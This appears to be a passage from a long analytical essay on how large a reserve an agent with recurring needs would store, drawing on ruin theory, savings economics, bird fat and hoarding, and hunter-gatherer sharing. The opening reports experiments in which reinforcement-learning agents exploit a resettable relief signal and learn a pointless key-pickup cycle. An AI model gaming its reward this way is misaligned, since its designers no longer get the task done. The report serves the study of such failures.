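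The failed agents scored about 0.7, close to the limit on relief and less than half of what they could have scored. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. Their choices were close to random, and in two of the four settings they used the reset less often than chance would predict. Metoyer therefore concluded that the agents had failed to learn the task, rather than the stronger claim that they had learned to cheat. They may have failed because their needs were already near zero, so picking up the key or opening the door relieved almost nothing and the reward no longer guided them towards the goal.

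A large enough penalty for resetting fixed the problem. In one of the four settings, agents solved the task in 1 of 20 runs when resetting carried no penalty and in 3 of 20 when the penalty was 0.01, but in all 20 when it was 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small. In the same setting, agents with only the reward for reaching the goal solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. The relief signal therefore helped a great deal when agents couldn't reset it, but was worse than no signal when they could reset it without penalty.

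The experiments also compared a net-relief reward with a fixed bonus for each event, whose total has no ceiling. Agents with the fixed bonus picked up the key about 297 times per episode in all 20 runs. Under the same training settings, no agent with the net-relief reward did this. But when Metoyer turned on a common rescaling step in training and made the needs grow quickly, most agents with the net-relief reward also kept picking up the key and dropping it. This left them with negative relief scores because their other two needs stayed high. The ceiling on net relief held, as it must, but it didn't stop the agents from learning a pointless cycle.

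Metoyer fixed the predictions before running the experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. The check that solving the task beats not solving it was done afterwards, and only on sampled layouts. The experiments are good evidence that a learner can fail on a bounded reward even when the best plan under that reward is harmless. They don't test long lifetimes or hoarding, since every episode ended within 640 steps and restored the needs to 0.5, and the agents had no supplies to store.

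## How large a reserve a lasting need requires

Most of the wants compared above give an agent some reason to store food if its supply can fail, but they don't determine how much. The amounts calculated below are illustrations based on an invented household of ten ration agents that shares one store and acts as a single agent. The household needs ten rations a day, or 3,650 a year.

### A store that nothing refills

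Suppose the household receives one shipment and nothing afterwards. Let *c* be the 3,650 rations it takes out at the end of each year, and let *g* be the yearly rate at which the store grows. A breeding herd or money lent at interest can grow. Grain in a barn cannot, so *g* is at most zero, and it is negative if some of the grain rots each year.

One ration stored today becomes (1 + *g*)ᵏ rations after *k* years, so the household has to set aside *c*/(1 + *g*)ᵏ today to cover year *k*. To cover *T* years it needs

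S = *c*/(1 + *g*) + *c*/(1 + *g*)² + … + *c*/(1 + *g*)ᵀ.

Multiplying by 1 + *g* and subtracting, as with the discounted series of meals, leaves *g*S = *c* − *c*/(1 + *g*)ᵀ, so

S = *c* × [1 − (1 + *g*)⁻ᵀ] / *g*.

If *g* = 0, every term of the series is *c*, and S is *cT*.

| What happens to the store each year | Rations needed for 30 years | For 100 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grows by 2% | 81,700 | 157,300 | 182,500 |
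| It keeps its value | 109,500 | 365,000 | No finite amount |
| It shrinks by 2% | 152,100 | 1,190,000 | No finite amount |

If the store grows, (1 + *g*)⁻ᵀ falls towards zero as *T* increases, and the reserve needed approaches *c*/*g*, or 182,500 rations. A store of that size grows by 2 per cent, or 3,650 rations, a year, which is as much as the household eats, so it never runs out. Feeding the household forever requires a reserve only 16 per cent larger than feeding it for a century.

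If the store shrinks, the household must put away about 7.5 rations now for each one it will eat a hundred years from now. To last a thousand years, it would need about 108 trillion rations, roughly 30 million times as many as it would eat in that time.

Decay therefore makes a renewable source more attractive than a stockpile. Suppose the household could buy a field that yields 3,650 rations every year, at a price of 200,000 rations. If its store grows by 2 per cent a year, it should never buy the field, because 182,500 rations will feed it forever. If its store keeps its value, the field is cheaper for any plan longer than about 55 years. If its store shrinks by 2 per cent a year, the field is cheaper for any plan longer than about 37 years. The field grows food shortly before the household eats it, so no ration has to be stored for a century. A breeding herd has the same advantage, because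 it is a renewable source as well as a store.

The household still has to keep control of the field, but defending it against rivals is a separate problem from deciding how much food to store.

### A supply that varies from day to day

Suppose the household owns a field that yields 11 rations a day on average. Its average surplus, *m*, is then 1 ration a day. The daily yield has a standard deviation, *s*, of 10 rations, so a run of bad days can empty the store. Ruin theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of insurance, gives the chance that the store ever runs out.

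Lecture notes from Columbia University treat a simple case, an insurer whose reserve goes up by 1 each day with probability *p* and down by 1 with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Let *f* be the chance that the reserve ever falls one unit below its present level. Either it falls today, or it rises today and later falls two units, which has probability *f*². So

*f* = *q* + *pf*²,

which has the solutions *f* = 1 and *f* = *q*/*p*. If *p* is above one half, the reserve tends to rise and may never come back down, and the right solution is *q*/*p*. An insurer with a reserve of *i* goes broke only if it falls *i* levels one after another, which has probability (*q*/*p*)ⁱ. If *p* is one half or less, it is certain to go broke eventually, however large its reserve.

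For the household, the chance of ever running out from a reserve of *x* rations is

exp(−2*mx*/*s*²).

This follows from a theorem in *MATH180C*, a set of UC San Diego course notes. The theorem concerns Brownian motion with drift, a standard model of a quantity that wanders randomly around a steady trend, and gives the chance that the quantity reaches an upper level before a lower one. If the lower level is an empty store and the upper level goes to infinity, the household's chance of never running out is 1 − exp(−2*mx*/*s*²).

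Solving for the reserve gives *x* = (*s*²/2*m*) × ln(1/risk), which is 50 × ln(1/risk) for this household. The household needs about 230 rations, enough for 23 days, to limit the risk to 1 per cent, and about 691 to limit it to one in a million. Cutting the risk by a factor of 10,000 therefore only triples the reserve. The insurer needs the same number of units if it gains one with probability 0.505 and loses one with probability 0.495.

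The exponential formula is only an approximation when losses come in lumps. *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) proves that as a scaling factor *n* makes losses smaller and more frequent, the error is at most a constant multiple of 1/√*n*, whatever the size of the reserve.

The household could also acquire more fields instead of more food. With two fields that vary independently, its surplus averages 12 rations with a variance of 200, so it needs a reserve of only about 38 rations to keep its risk at 1 per cent. A third field reduces this reserve to 30, and no number of further fields would bring it below about 21. The second field therefore provides nearly all of the reduction possible from adding fields.

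### Limiting the reserve

The 230 rations are only a starting reserve. The formula assumes that the household stores its whole surplus, so the reserve keeps growing by about a ration a day for as long as the household lasts. A household that wants only its daily food might prefer to keep 230 rations and give away the rest.

If it does, a long enough run of bad days will empty the store sooner or later. Starting from a full store with a limit of *b* rations, the average time until this happens is

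(*s*²/2*m*²) × [exp(2*mb*/*s*²) − 1] − *b*/*m*.

With a limit of 230 rations, the household lasts about 4,700 days (13 years) on average, and with a limit of 691, it lasts about 50 million days (137,000 years). The limit needed grows only with the logarithm of the average lifetime.

To have any chance of lasting forever, the household has to keep raising the limit. With a limit of *b* rations, its risk of running out on a given day is about 0.02 × exp(−*b*/50). If it raises the limit to 100 × ln *t* on day *t*, the risk is about 0.02/*t*², which falls fast enough to give it that chance, as it did for the agent that kept adding fences. The limit then grows without end but very slowly, reaching about 1,400 rations after a million days and about 2,100 after a billion.

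The required reserve grows this slowly only if the field produces a surplus. The table below gives the reserve a household needs for an even chance of lasting a million days (about 2,700 years) or 100 million days. The household with a surplus gives away anything above its limit, while the others start with the reserve and store any leftovers on good days.

| Average yield per day | Average surplus per day | Reserve for a million days | Reserve for 100 million days |
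|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 510 | 740 |
| 10 | 0 | 6,700 | 67,000 |
| 9 | −1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

If the yield only matches the need on average, the reserve has to grow with the square root of the time. If the yield falls short, the reserve has to grow in proportion to the time, because the household is living off it. So a small surplus is much more important to the household than a large reserve.

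### How much safety is worth holding

A household usually gives up something to hold a reserve, such as storage space or food that it could have traded. Let *V* be the value it places on never running out, and let *h* be the burden of each ration in its starting reserve, measured on the same scale. It then wants the reserve that minimizes

*V* × exp(−2*mx*/*s*²) + *hx*.

Another ration is worth holding as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than *h*. The household stops when the two are equal, which gives a best reserve of

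*x* = (*s*²/2*m*) × ln(2*mV*/*hs*²).

With *h* = 1, this is 50 × ln(*V*/50). The best reserve is about 150 rations if survival is worth 1,000, about 495 if it is worth a million, and about 841 if it is worth a billion. A household in the last case values survival a million times more than one in the first, but holds less than six times as much food. Dividing the burden *h* by 1,000 adds about 345 rations, as does multiplying *V* by 1,000.

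A company faces a related choice in de Finetti's dividend problem, where it wants to pay its owners the highest expected total of discounted dividends before it goes broke. Under a barrier strategy, which *De Finetti's Control for Refracted Skew Brownian Motion* (2024) describes, the company pays out anything that would take its reserve above a fixed level. *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) gives conditions under which no other strategy does better. For a company with the household's surplus and variation, the best level is about 282 if it discounts at 0.1 per cent a day, 526 at 0.01 per cent, and 759 at 0.001 per cent. The company will eventually go broke, which it accepts because it gives little weight to dividends in the distant future.

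#### Caring only about survival

If holding food is no burden, *h* is zero and the formula gives no best reserve. Every extra ration lowers the risk a little but never to zero. The household would go from 691 rations to 806 to reduce its risk from one in a million to one in ten million, then add another 115 to cut it tenfold again. An agent whose want must never go unmet is in the same position.

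Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, studied agents who choose the average and variance of their income but can never reduce the variance to zero. He compared an agent that cares only about survival with one that also gets immediate utility from its choices. The survival agent's value from wealth *y* is 1 − exp(−λ*y*), where λ depends on the best available choice. This value rises with wealth at every level, so the agent always prefers more. As the agent's discount rate approaches zero, λ approaches 2*m*/*s*², the same formula as the household's.

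Dutta proved that the survival agent makes the same choice however large its reserve is. If it doesn't discount the future, it picks the option with the highest ratio of average surplus to variance. Suppose it can choose between the household's field and one with twice the average surplus and twice the standard deviation. With 230 rations in store, it has a 1 per cent risk of running out on the first field and a 10 per cent risk on the second. It will choose the first field, although it is less productive, no matter how many rations it has.

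Dutta showed that, for a class of utility functions, an agent that also gets immediate utility accepts a lower average and more variance as it gets richer, in return for more utility now. The chance of failure approaches zero for both this agent and the survival agent as their starting wealth grows, but it falls more slowly for this agent because it uses its wealth for more than survival.

### Losses with no usual size

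The exponential formula assumes that very large losses are extremely rare, which isn't always true. A single fire or flood might destroy more food than ten years of ordinary bad harvests. Losses are called light-tailed if the chance of a huge loss falls at least exponentially as its size increases, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. *Ruin probability of a discrete-time risk process with proportional reinsurance and investment* (2013) notes that the standard exponential limit on the risk of ruin exists only for light-tailed losses.

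*Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives both laws for an insurer with a steady income and random losses. If the losses are light-tailed, its risk falls exponentially with its reserve *x*. If they are heavy-tailed, its risk from a large reserve is about

(λ/*m*) × ∫ₓ^∞ P(loss > *z*) d*z*,

where λ is now the average number of losses per day and *m* is the average surplus. A more general version, Veraverbeke's theorem, is the subject of *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem* (2014). It applies to a class of losses that mathematicians call subexponential. For these, the chance that two losses together exceed a very high level is close to twice the chance that one does so alone. Ruin from a large reserve therefore usually comes from one enormous loss and not from a run of bad luck.

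For the Pareto distribution, a common model of heavy-tailed losses, the chance of a loss above *z* is (β/*z*)^α, so the integral falls only as *x*^(1−α). *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026) has the same power in a model of insurance claims over PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, where one claim may lead to others.

Two smaller households illustrate the difference. Each has one loss a day on average, with an average size of 1 ration, and an income of 1.25 rations a day. The first has light-tailed, exponentially distributed losses, so its risk with a reserve of *x* rations is 0.8 × exp(−0.2*x*). The second has Pareto losses with α = 2, so its risk is about 1/*x* when *x* is large.

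| | Light-tailed losses | Heavy-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve for a 1% risk | 22 | A little over 100 |
| Reserve for a one-in-a-million risk | 68 | 1,000,000 |
| Best reserve if survival is worth 1,000 | 25 | 32 |
| Best reserve if survival is worth a million | 60 | 1,000 |
| Best reserve if survival is worth a billion | 94 | 31,600 |

The last three rows again assume a burden of 1 for each ration held. The household with heavy-tailed losses then minimizes *V*/*x* + *x*, so its best reserve is the square root of *V*. The figure of 32 is rough, because 1/*x* is a poor approximation for small reserves. For other values of α, the best reserve grows as *V* to the power 1/α. The agent still does best to stop at some point, but the size of its best reserve now depends heavily on how much it cares about survival.

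Sharing losses may not help much. *Ruin probability of a discrete-time risk process* also covers proportional reinsurance, in which another company takes a fixed share of every loss. The remaining losses are smaller but have the same α, so the reserve still has to grow as a power. A contract that covered everything above a fixed amount would remove the tail, if the other company could always pay.

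### Patient and impatient savers

Economists study the same problem under the name of precautionary saving, which is saving against the possibility of bad times. In their models, unlike in ruin formulas, savers choose how much to consume each year and can consume less now to have more later. Let *R* be the factor by which savings grow in a year, so *R* = 1.02 if they grow by 2 per cent, and let γ be the yearly discount factor.

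*Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) describes consumers impatient enough to spend down their savings if their income is steady. When their income varies, they also want a buffer, and this motive gets stronger as the buffer shrinks. The two motives balance at a target level of savings, so consumers save when they have less than the target and spend down their savings when they have more.

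In this model, the savings target can be finite even though consuming nothing is infinitely bad and income sometimes falls to zero. So an agent can regard going hungry as the worst possible outcome and still decide that it has saved enough.

What matters is a particular kind of patience. Carroll and Shanker show that each consumer has a target if

E[(*R*γ)^(1/ρ) / *G*] < 1,

where ρ measures the consumer's aversion to risk and *G* is the factor by which the lasting part of their income grows. They call this condition strong growth impatience. It prevents the ratio of a consumer's resources to their lasting income from growing without limit. A consumer whose income doubles therefore wants about twice the buffer. For a household whose income and need never grow, *G* is 1 and the condition reduces to *R*γ < 1, meaning that savings grow more slowly than the household discounts.

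An agent that discounts at 0.1 per cent a day, as the ration agent did for most of the six forms of its want, is impatient unless its store grows by more than about 44 per cent a year. With a discount of 0.001 per cent a day, growth of 0.37 per cent a year is enough to make it patient. An agent that doesn't discount at all is patient if its store grows even slightly. If its store shrinks, *R*γ is below 1 and even this agent is impatient.

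#### When patient savers never stop

For patient savers, by contrast, Chamberlain and Wilson proved in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (2000) that consumption eventually grows without limit. The result applies to a consumer who lives forever and faces a long-run interest rate higher than the discount rate, so that *R*γ is above 1, even if income and the interest rate both vary unpredictably. Wealth must then grow without limit too, since nobody can consume more than they have.

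In the borderline case, *R*γ = 1, the outcome depends on how uncertain future income is. If the consumer knows all their future income, consumption never falls and generally settles at a finite level, the highest they can sustain. If that income is uncertain enough, consumption again grows without limit, with probability 1.

The proof starts from the marginal utility of consumption, *u*′(*c*), which is how much a little more consumption would add. If *R*γ = 1, a consumer who is saving as well as possible has

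*u*′(*c*ₜ) ≥ E[*u*′(*c*ₜ₊₁)],

because otherwise they would do better by saving a little more today. Marginal utility is therefore a quantity that never falls below zero and, on average, never rises. A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob implies that such a quantity eventually settles down.

Suppose marginal utility settled above zero. Consumption would then stay close to some finite level while the total value of future income remained uncertain. Savings would drift without limit, because steady spending can't keep matching unpredictable income. They couldn't fall forever, because the consumer can borrow only so much, and if they rose forever, the consumer would do better to consume more. So marginal utility has to settle at zero. For a consumer who always gains something from consuming more, that happens only as consumption grows without limit.

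Chamberlain and Wilson admitted that this is not a very convincing economic explanation. They also warned against attributing the result simply to risk aversion, which would explain higher average savings but not consumption that grows without limit. A risk-averse consumer who has quadratic utility and plans for a fixed number of years may respond to greater uncertainty by spending exactly their income each year.

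Schechtman (1976) studied a consumer who can't borrow, doesn't discount the future and earns no interest. As time goes on and the planning horizon gets longer, consumption approaches average income, but savings grow without limit even though the consumer's appetite is bounded.

### A saver who can have enough

None of this yet applies to the household, because Chamberlain and Wilson assumed that utility always rises with consumption, though never above a fixed limit. The household gains nothing from an eleventh ration on the same day.

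By the same argument, marginal utility still settles at zero, but for a household with a satiation point it reaches zero once everyone has had a full ration. Consumption therefore settles at ten rations a day instead of growing without limit. Chamberlain and Wilson describe their consumer as converging to "bliss", the point where more consumption adds no utility. Reaching that point would take infinite consumption for their consumer, while the household can reach it every day.

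The household's savings also have a ceiling. Cochrane (2012), in *Long-Run Mean-Variance Analysis in a Diffusion Environment*, compared two investors in the same market. One has a power utility function, which never stops rising, and consumes without limit if investments do well. The other has a quadratic utility function with a bliss point, and this investor's wealth never exceeds the amount that would pay for bliss forever, bliss consumption divided by the interest rate. As wealth approaches this ceiling, the investor moves out of risky investments.

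At 2 per cent interest, the household's ceiling is 3,650/0.02, or 182,500 rations, the same amount that a single shipment needed to contain to feed it forever. Cochrane's investor can trade in a market that covers every risk in the model, which Chamberlain and Wilson's consumer can't do. The household's ceiling doesn't depend on such a market if it has a safe store that grows at a fixed rate, because with 182,500 rations it could eat its fill forever even if its field never produced again. The store may still grow beyond that, because the household has no use for the surplus, but it wouldn't give up anything to make the store grow.

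How hard the household works to reach the ceiling depends on how bad partial hunger is. The score min(*x*, 1) gives the same total to two days on half rations as to one full day and one day without food. An agent with this score has no reason to eat less today to avoid a worse shortage tomorrow, at least when *R*γ = 1, so it stores only what it can't use. Chamberlain and Wilson note that their result can fail for a similar reason, when utility is linear over a wide enough range and income is bounded. If the score is instead 1 − (1 − *x*)² up to a full ration, half a ration scores 0.75, so two half days are better than one full day and one empty one. A household with this score would cut its meals early to build up its store.

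The ceiling also requires a store that nothing can destroy. *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020) shows that in models of consumers without a satiation point, the saving rate may approach 100 per cent as consumers get richer if savings can suffer losses. A household with a satiation point has a simpler problem. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fire destroys its entire store, and that the household can't survive this. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is then at most 37 per cent, even with a billion rations. If it divides the food between two stores that burn independently, and refills a lost one within the year, its chance of surviving the fires for a thousand years is 99.9 per cent.

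## What animals and people with recurring needs actually store

Every animal that can't eat all the time has to keep a reserve, just as the household of ten ration agents does. This is especially hard for small birds in winter, because small bodies lose heat quickly for their size and short days leave little time to feed. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* describes the tits and chickadees, birds of 8 to 20 grams, many of which stay in cold regions when there may be hardly any insects or seeds.

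### Fat in small birds

Fat keeps a bird from starving, but a heavier bird burns more energy and is worse at escaping hawks. Since the 1980s, biologists have treated a bird's best weight as a balance between these dangers. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016), in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*, built a simple model of this balance. An animal burns one unit of reserves per period and finds food with probability *p*. When it finds food, it can eat up to ten units. With reserves of *r*, its chance of surviving a period is

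*s*(*r*) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*r* − 1))) − 0.01*r*.

The first term is the chance of not starving, which is 50 per cent at 1 unit and almost 100 per cent at 2 units. The second subtracts one percentage point for each unit the animal carries, because extra weight exposes it to predators and injury. An animal with 2 units therefore has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the period, and one with 7 units has a 93 per cent chance.

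Nettle and colleagues then worked backwards from the last of 100 periods. If F(*r*, *t*) is the best chance of living to the end from reserves *r* at time *t*, and *n* is the amount the animal eats if it finds food, then

F(*r*, *t*) = *s*(*r*) × max over *n* of [*p*F(*r* + *n* − 1, *t* + 1) + (1 − *p*)F(*r* − 1, *t* + 1)].

The best policy is to build up a buffer of a certain size and then eat only enough to maintain it.

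| Chance of finding food | Best reserve | Empty periods in a row that would leave it with 1 unit | Chance of such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 0.4 | 7 | 6 | 4.7% |

The animal in the last row is more likely to starve than the one above it, but it still doesn't store an eighth unit, because that unit would be a burden in every period, including those when food is plentiful. If each unit takes off 20 percentage points instead of one, the animal with *p* = 0.4 carries only one unit more than an animal that always finds food.

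Nettle and colleagues also found that once the animal was planning 20 periods ahead, a longer horizon didn't change its best reserve. The household's best reserve, by contrast, rose with the value it placed on survival, because the household weighed that value against the burden of storage. The animal weighs one risk to its life against another.

The household would be in the animal's position if its store attracted raiders. With a limit of *b* rations, its risk of running out on a given day was about 0.02 × exp(−*b*/50). Suppose each stored ration also adds one in a million to the daily chance that raiders destroy the household. The total daily risk is then

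0.02 × exp(−*b*/50) + *b*/1,000,000,

which is lowest at *b* = 50 × ln 400, or about 300 rations. Multiplying the whole expression by the value of survival doesn't move its lowest point. A household that valued survival a million times more would still store 300 rations, and so would one that planned to live forever. If raiders were a thousand times less likely to come, the best limit would rise to about 645.

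#### What the birds do

Experiments on birds mostly support the prediction that unreliable food leads to more fat. Nettle and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which researchers gave captive greenfinches the same total amount of food either freely or at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the eleven birds gained weight significantly on the unpredictable schedule. Among willow tits, subordinate birds carry the most fat, as Hobbes would expect of creatures whose neighbours can push them off their food. But when researchers removed the dominant birds from flocks, the subordinates lost weight.

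The weight gains are small. Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, review a 19-week experiment on starlings in which researchers removed food for a random five hours on five days a week. The birds ended up about 2.7 per cent heavier, although they ate slightly less in total than birds with constant food. Their feathers regrew more slowly, which suggests that they stored the fat by spending less energy on maintaining their bodies.

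The experimental results are mixed. Zebra finches don't seem to respond to unpredictable food, and starlings lost weight when unpredictable gaps cut their feeding time by 40 per cent, though they gained weight when the gaps cut it by 29 per cent. It is also unclear whether birds respond to uncertainty itself. In one experiment, starlings that lost food for four hours at the same time each day gained as much weight as those that lost it at random times. Bateson and Pepper point out that the birds on the fixed schedule may not have learned it.

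The evidence on predators comes mainly from comparisons over time and between species. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* reports that midwinter fat in some shorebirds and forest birds has fallen over recent decades. Researchers have linked the fall to the recovery of birds of prey after bans on the pesticide DDT in the 1970s. Predators are not the only limit on fat, however. *Beyond Circannual Fattening* followed snowfinches, which live high in the mountains, where predators are probably scarce. Their fat peaked in midwinter and dropped sharply between February and March. The study did not measure predation, but the drop is hard to explain if birds with few predators keep all the fat they can store. Carrying fat takes energy, and the birds have less need for it by March.

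### Food-hoarding animals

Hoarders avoid this weight by storing food outside their bodies. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* distinguishes larder hoarders, such as bees and hamsters, which put everything in one place they can defend, from scatter hoarders, such as many tits, which hide items in separate places because they can't defend a central store. Instead of hoarding, animals can migrate, live off body fat, hibernate or steal from those that do hoard, according to *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt’s Voles (Lasiopodomys brandtii)*.

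Hoarders lose some of the food they hide to theft, forgetting and spoilage, so they have to store more than they will eat. If the ration agent wanted 100 rations from its caches and expected to lose 60 per cent of whatever it hid, it would have to hide 250, and it would stop there. A hoard larger than the need is therefore not evidence of unlimited demand.

Theft also affects how much effort storing food is worth. *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density* explains that a scatter hoarder loses less food if it carries it further and spaces its caches more widely, but uses more energy. *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity* describes squirrels that put more effort into caching when food is more valuable or harder to find, which is what an animal weighing future meals against present effort should do.

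Less is known about what makes a hoarder stop. Tits hoard most in autumn and sometimes again in early spring, and black-capped chickadees hoard more as the days get shorter. But according to the coal tit paper, researchers have paid relatively little attention to the rules by which a bird decides whether to hoard a particular item. Hoarding slows after a seasonal peak, but this doesn't show that the bird has judged its store to be sufficient, because it may be responding to daylight.

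An animal that hoards seasonally needs only enough food to last until the next harvest, not enough for its whole life. The time between harvests would be the same for a bird that lived a thousand years. That bird would live through some harsher winters than an ordinary bird does, so it might want a larger margin, but it wouldn't need a thousand winters' food. The same reasoning applies to any long-lived agent whose supply renews itself. It fails if the supply may one day stop for good, which chickadees don't prepare for.

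### Fat in people

Nettle and colleagues proposed that people have inherited the same response as the birds. According to their insurance hypothesis, signs that food may run short make people store more fat, even in a rich country where food is plentiful overall. They combined 301 associations from 125 studies of body weight and food insecurity (limited or uncertain access to adequate food) and found that the odds of high body weight were 21 per cent higher among food-insecure people.

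That average combines very different results. The odds were about 50 per cent higher among women in high-income countries, but there was no association in men or in poorer countries, and little or none in children. There were also signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Adding 26 estimated missing results reduced the increase in odds from 21 to about 13 per cent. Only 14 of the 301 associations were based on change over time, and 178 came from the United States.

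Nettle and colleagues suggested that carrying extra weight was more dangerous for men in the past, when they travelled further and fought more. In their model, an animal in enough danger ignores food insecurity, but it also becomes extremely lean. Men's weight, however, has risen as steeply as women's around the world. They concluded that food insecurity could be only part of the explanation.

Their explanation for poorer countries is that unreliable food makes an animal want a larger reserve, but small meals make that reserve much slower to build. In their simulations, the chance of finding food accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in reserves when the animal could eat up to 10 units in a period, but only 20 per cent when it could eat at most 2. In Trinidad and Tobago, people with insecure access to food were no heavier than others, but they were more likely to say they were trying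 to gain weight. People and animals may therefore hold smaller reserves than they want.

#### Objections to the insurance hypothesis

Wells (2017), in *Obesity is not just elevated adiposity*, objected that a model of how animals store energy doesn't explain obesity, which is a disturbed state of the metabolism. He thought the association between food insecurity and obesity in women was most likely due to poverty, which makes fattening food harder to resist. Nettle and colleagues had found the association only slightly weaker in studies that adjusted for income and similar factors, but such adjustments may miss much of what poverty does. *Food Insecurity and Adolescent Obesity in the United States* fits Wells's view better. It found that moderate food insecurity was associated with obesity but severe insecurity was not, and it attributes the link mainly to poor diet. *The Direct and Moderating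 Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, from an upper-middle-income country, links severe insecurity to obesity and finds no difference between the sexes, which doesn't match the pattern in the earlier studies.

Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to full food insecurity and measured their weight, though such an experiment would help settle the matter. Bateson and Pepper describe three partial tests, in which women who watched a video about food shortages caused by climate change then more strongly preferred energy-dense food. In another study, food-insecure people ate about 700 kilocalories a day more than others when they could take what they liked from vending machines for three days. In daily life, however, food-insecure women in rich countries generally report eating no more than other women, and sometimes less.

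Another theory is closer to the case of an agent without predators. Speakman (2007), in *A Nonadaptive Scenario Explaining the Genetic Predisposition to Obesity*, argued that famines have been too rare and killed too few people to favour genes for storing fat. He proposed that once predators were no longer a serious danger to early humans, natural selection stopped removing genes for heavier bodies, and some spread by chance. Nettle and colleagues replied that extra weight must still have made foraging and fighting harder.

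If Speakman is right, the loss of predators removed an upper limit on fat without giving anyone a reason to want more, so weights drifted apart and many people stayed thin. The ration agent would behave differently because it chooses its reserve deliberately. If storage had no drawbacks, it would add to its reserve for any gain in safety, however small. Human fat is therefore weak evidence about how much such an agent would store.

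### People who store almost nothing

Some human societies store hardly any food. At a conference in 1966, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that hunter-gatherers, whom textbooks had described as always close to starvation, lived in "the original affluent society". He pointed out that people can satisfy their wants easily by producing much or by desiring little. He thought hunter-gatherers wanted few material things and had the means to get them, and he noted that they tended to eat all their food at once. In 1634 a Jesuit complained that the Montagnais of Canada feasted as if the animals they were about to hunt were already shut up in a stable.

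The anthropologist James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, narrowed the claim. "Egalitarian Societies" (1982), his most influential paper according to the Association of Social Anthropologists' obituary, *James Woodburn (1934–2022)*, distinguishes immediate-return societies from delayed-return societies. People in immediate-return societies usually get food soon after working for it and use it with little delay, while people in delayed-return societies wait longer for the results of their work and have stronger rights over property. Woodburn and a colleague later judged that Sahlins's theory had held up well for immediate-return societies, such as the Hadza and the Mbuti of central Africa, but less well for delayed-return ones.

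People in immediate-return societies share food with everyone present on the day they get it, according to P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*. Sharing gives them much of the security that stored food would. Suppose each of ten hunters brings back meat one day in four, independently of the others. A hunter who lived alone would have none on three days out of four, but the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent.

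It also makes accumulation difficult. People loudly demand their share, and successful hunters are expected to play down their catch. Some stop hunting for a while so that nobody suspects them of trying to raise their status. People who save to meet their needs are aiming for a certain number of future meals, but those who save for rank want more than other people have, so their target rises whenever their neighbours save more.

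Critics have questioned how much of this generalizes. Sahlins relied heavily on the claim that hunter-gatherers work only three to five hours a day, but later anthropologists found insufficient evidence for it. Some thought he should have relied instead on his idea that these people were confident their surroundings would keep providing for them. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) argues that the tradition of Sahlins and Woodburn made foraging societies look more alike than they are and wrongly assumed that early human ancestors must have lived the same way.

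The Hadza show that people with a need as urgent as hunger can live without much stored food if others will share and the land keeps supplying them, so their example doesn't show that people naturally want no reserve. A ration agent on its own would have no neighbours to ask and perhaps little reason to expect the land to keep supplying it.

### Household savings

In societies with wages and banks, people can save money for food they will buy decades later. If savings are a reserve against bad times, households with less certain incomes should hold more. Carroll and Samwick tested this in *How Important is Precautionary Saving*, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. They estimated how wealth rises with uncertainty, then simulated what would happen if every household's income were as certain as the safest group's. In the simulation, the wealth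 in their sample fell by between 39 and 46 per cent.

Other economists have found much smaller effects. Business owners have unusually variable incomes and also hold a lot of wealth for other reasons, such as running their businesses, so including them can make saving look like a response to risk when it isn't. When researchers studied owners and other households separately in the same survey, precautionary savings against variable labour income came to less than a tenth of total wealth in both groups. Estimates from a French study that asked people how likely they were to lose their jobs or income also seldom exceeded a tenth of wealth.

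The most common reason for saving may not account for the most savings. In a large European survey, more households said they were saving for unexpected events than for any other reason, but retirement savings made up about half of all household wealth.

More specifically, the models of impatient savers in the last section predict that people save when they are below a target and spend when they are above it. Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri (2006) tested this with Italian surveys from 2002 and 2004, which asked people how much they needed to keep for emergencies. They treated each answer as that person's target and compared it with how working-age people saved and spent. The results did not support the prediction. People can therefore name a finite amount that would be enough without adjusting their savings towards it as the models require, though their answers might also be poor measures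 of the targets they act on.

Retirement savings depend on a limited lifespan more than anything else people store. Workers expect their wages to stop and their lives to end some decades later, so they can aim to save enough to last until then. An agent that lives forever and keeps its income needs only a buffer against bad years. An immortal agent that expects to lose its income permanently has to live off its savings forever, which is possible with a finite store only if it grows.

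## Whether someone else can guarantee the supply

A worker saving for retirement expects wages to stop but usually doesn't expect a neighbour to take the savings. Unlike bad harvests and fires, rivals can respond to what an agent has stored, by trying to take its supplies or by building up their own strength in reply to its defences. Other people can also make an agent safer, by protecting what it has or promising to provide what it needs.

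### Reserves held against rivals

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that having rivals makes it reasonable to strike first. He wrote that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Someone who plants a field can therefore expect others to come together and take the crop, and perhaps his life or liberty too. Whoever takes the field then faces the same danger from the next invader. Hobbes thought the most reasonable protection was "anticipation", or mastering as many people as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power was great enough to be a threat.

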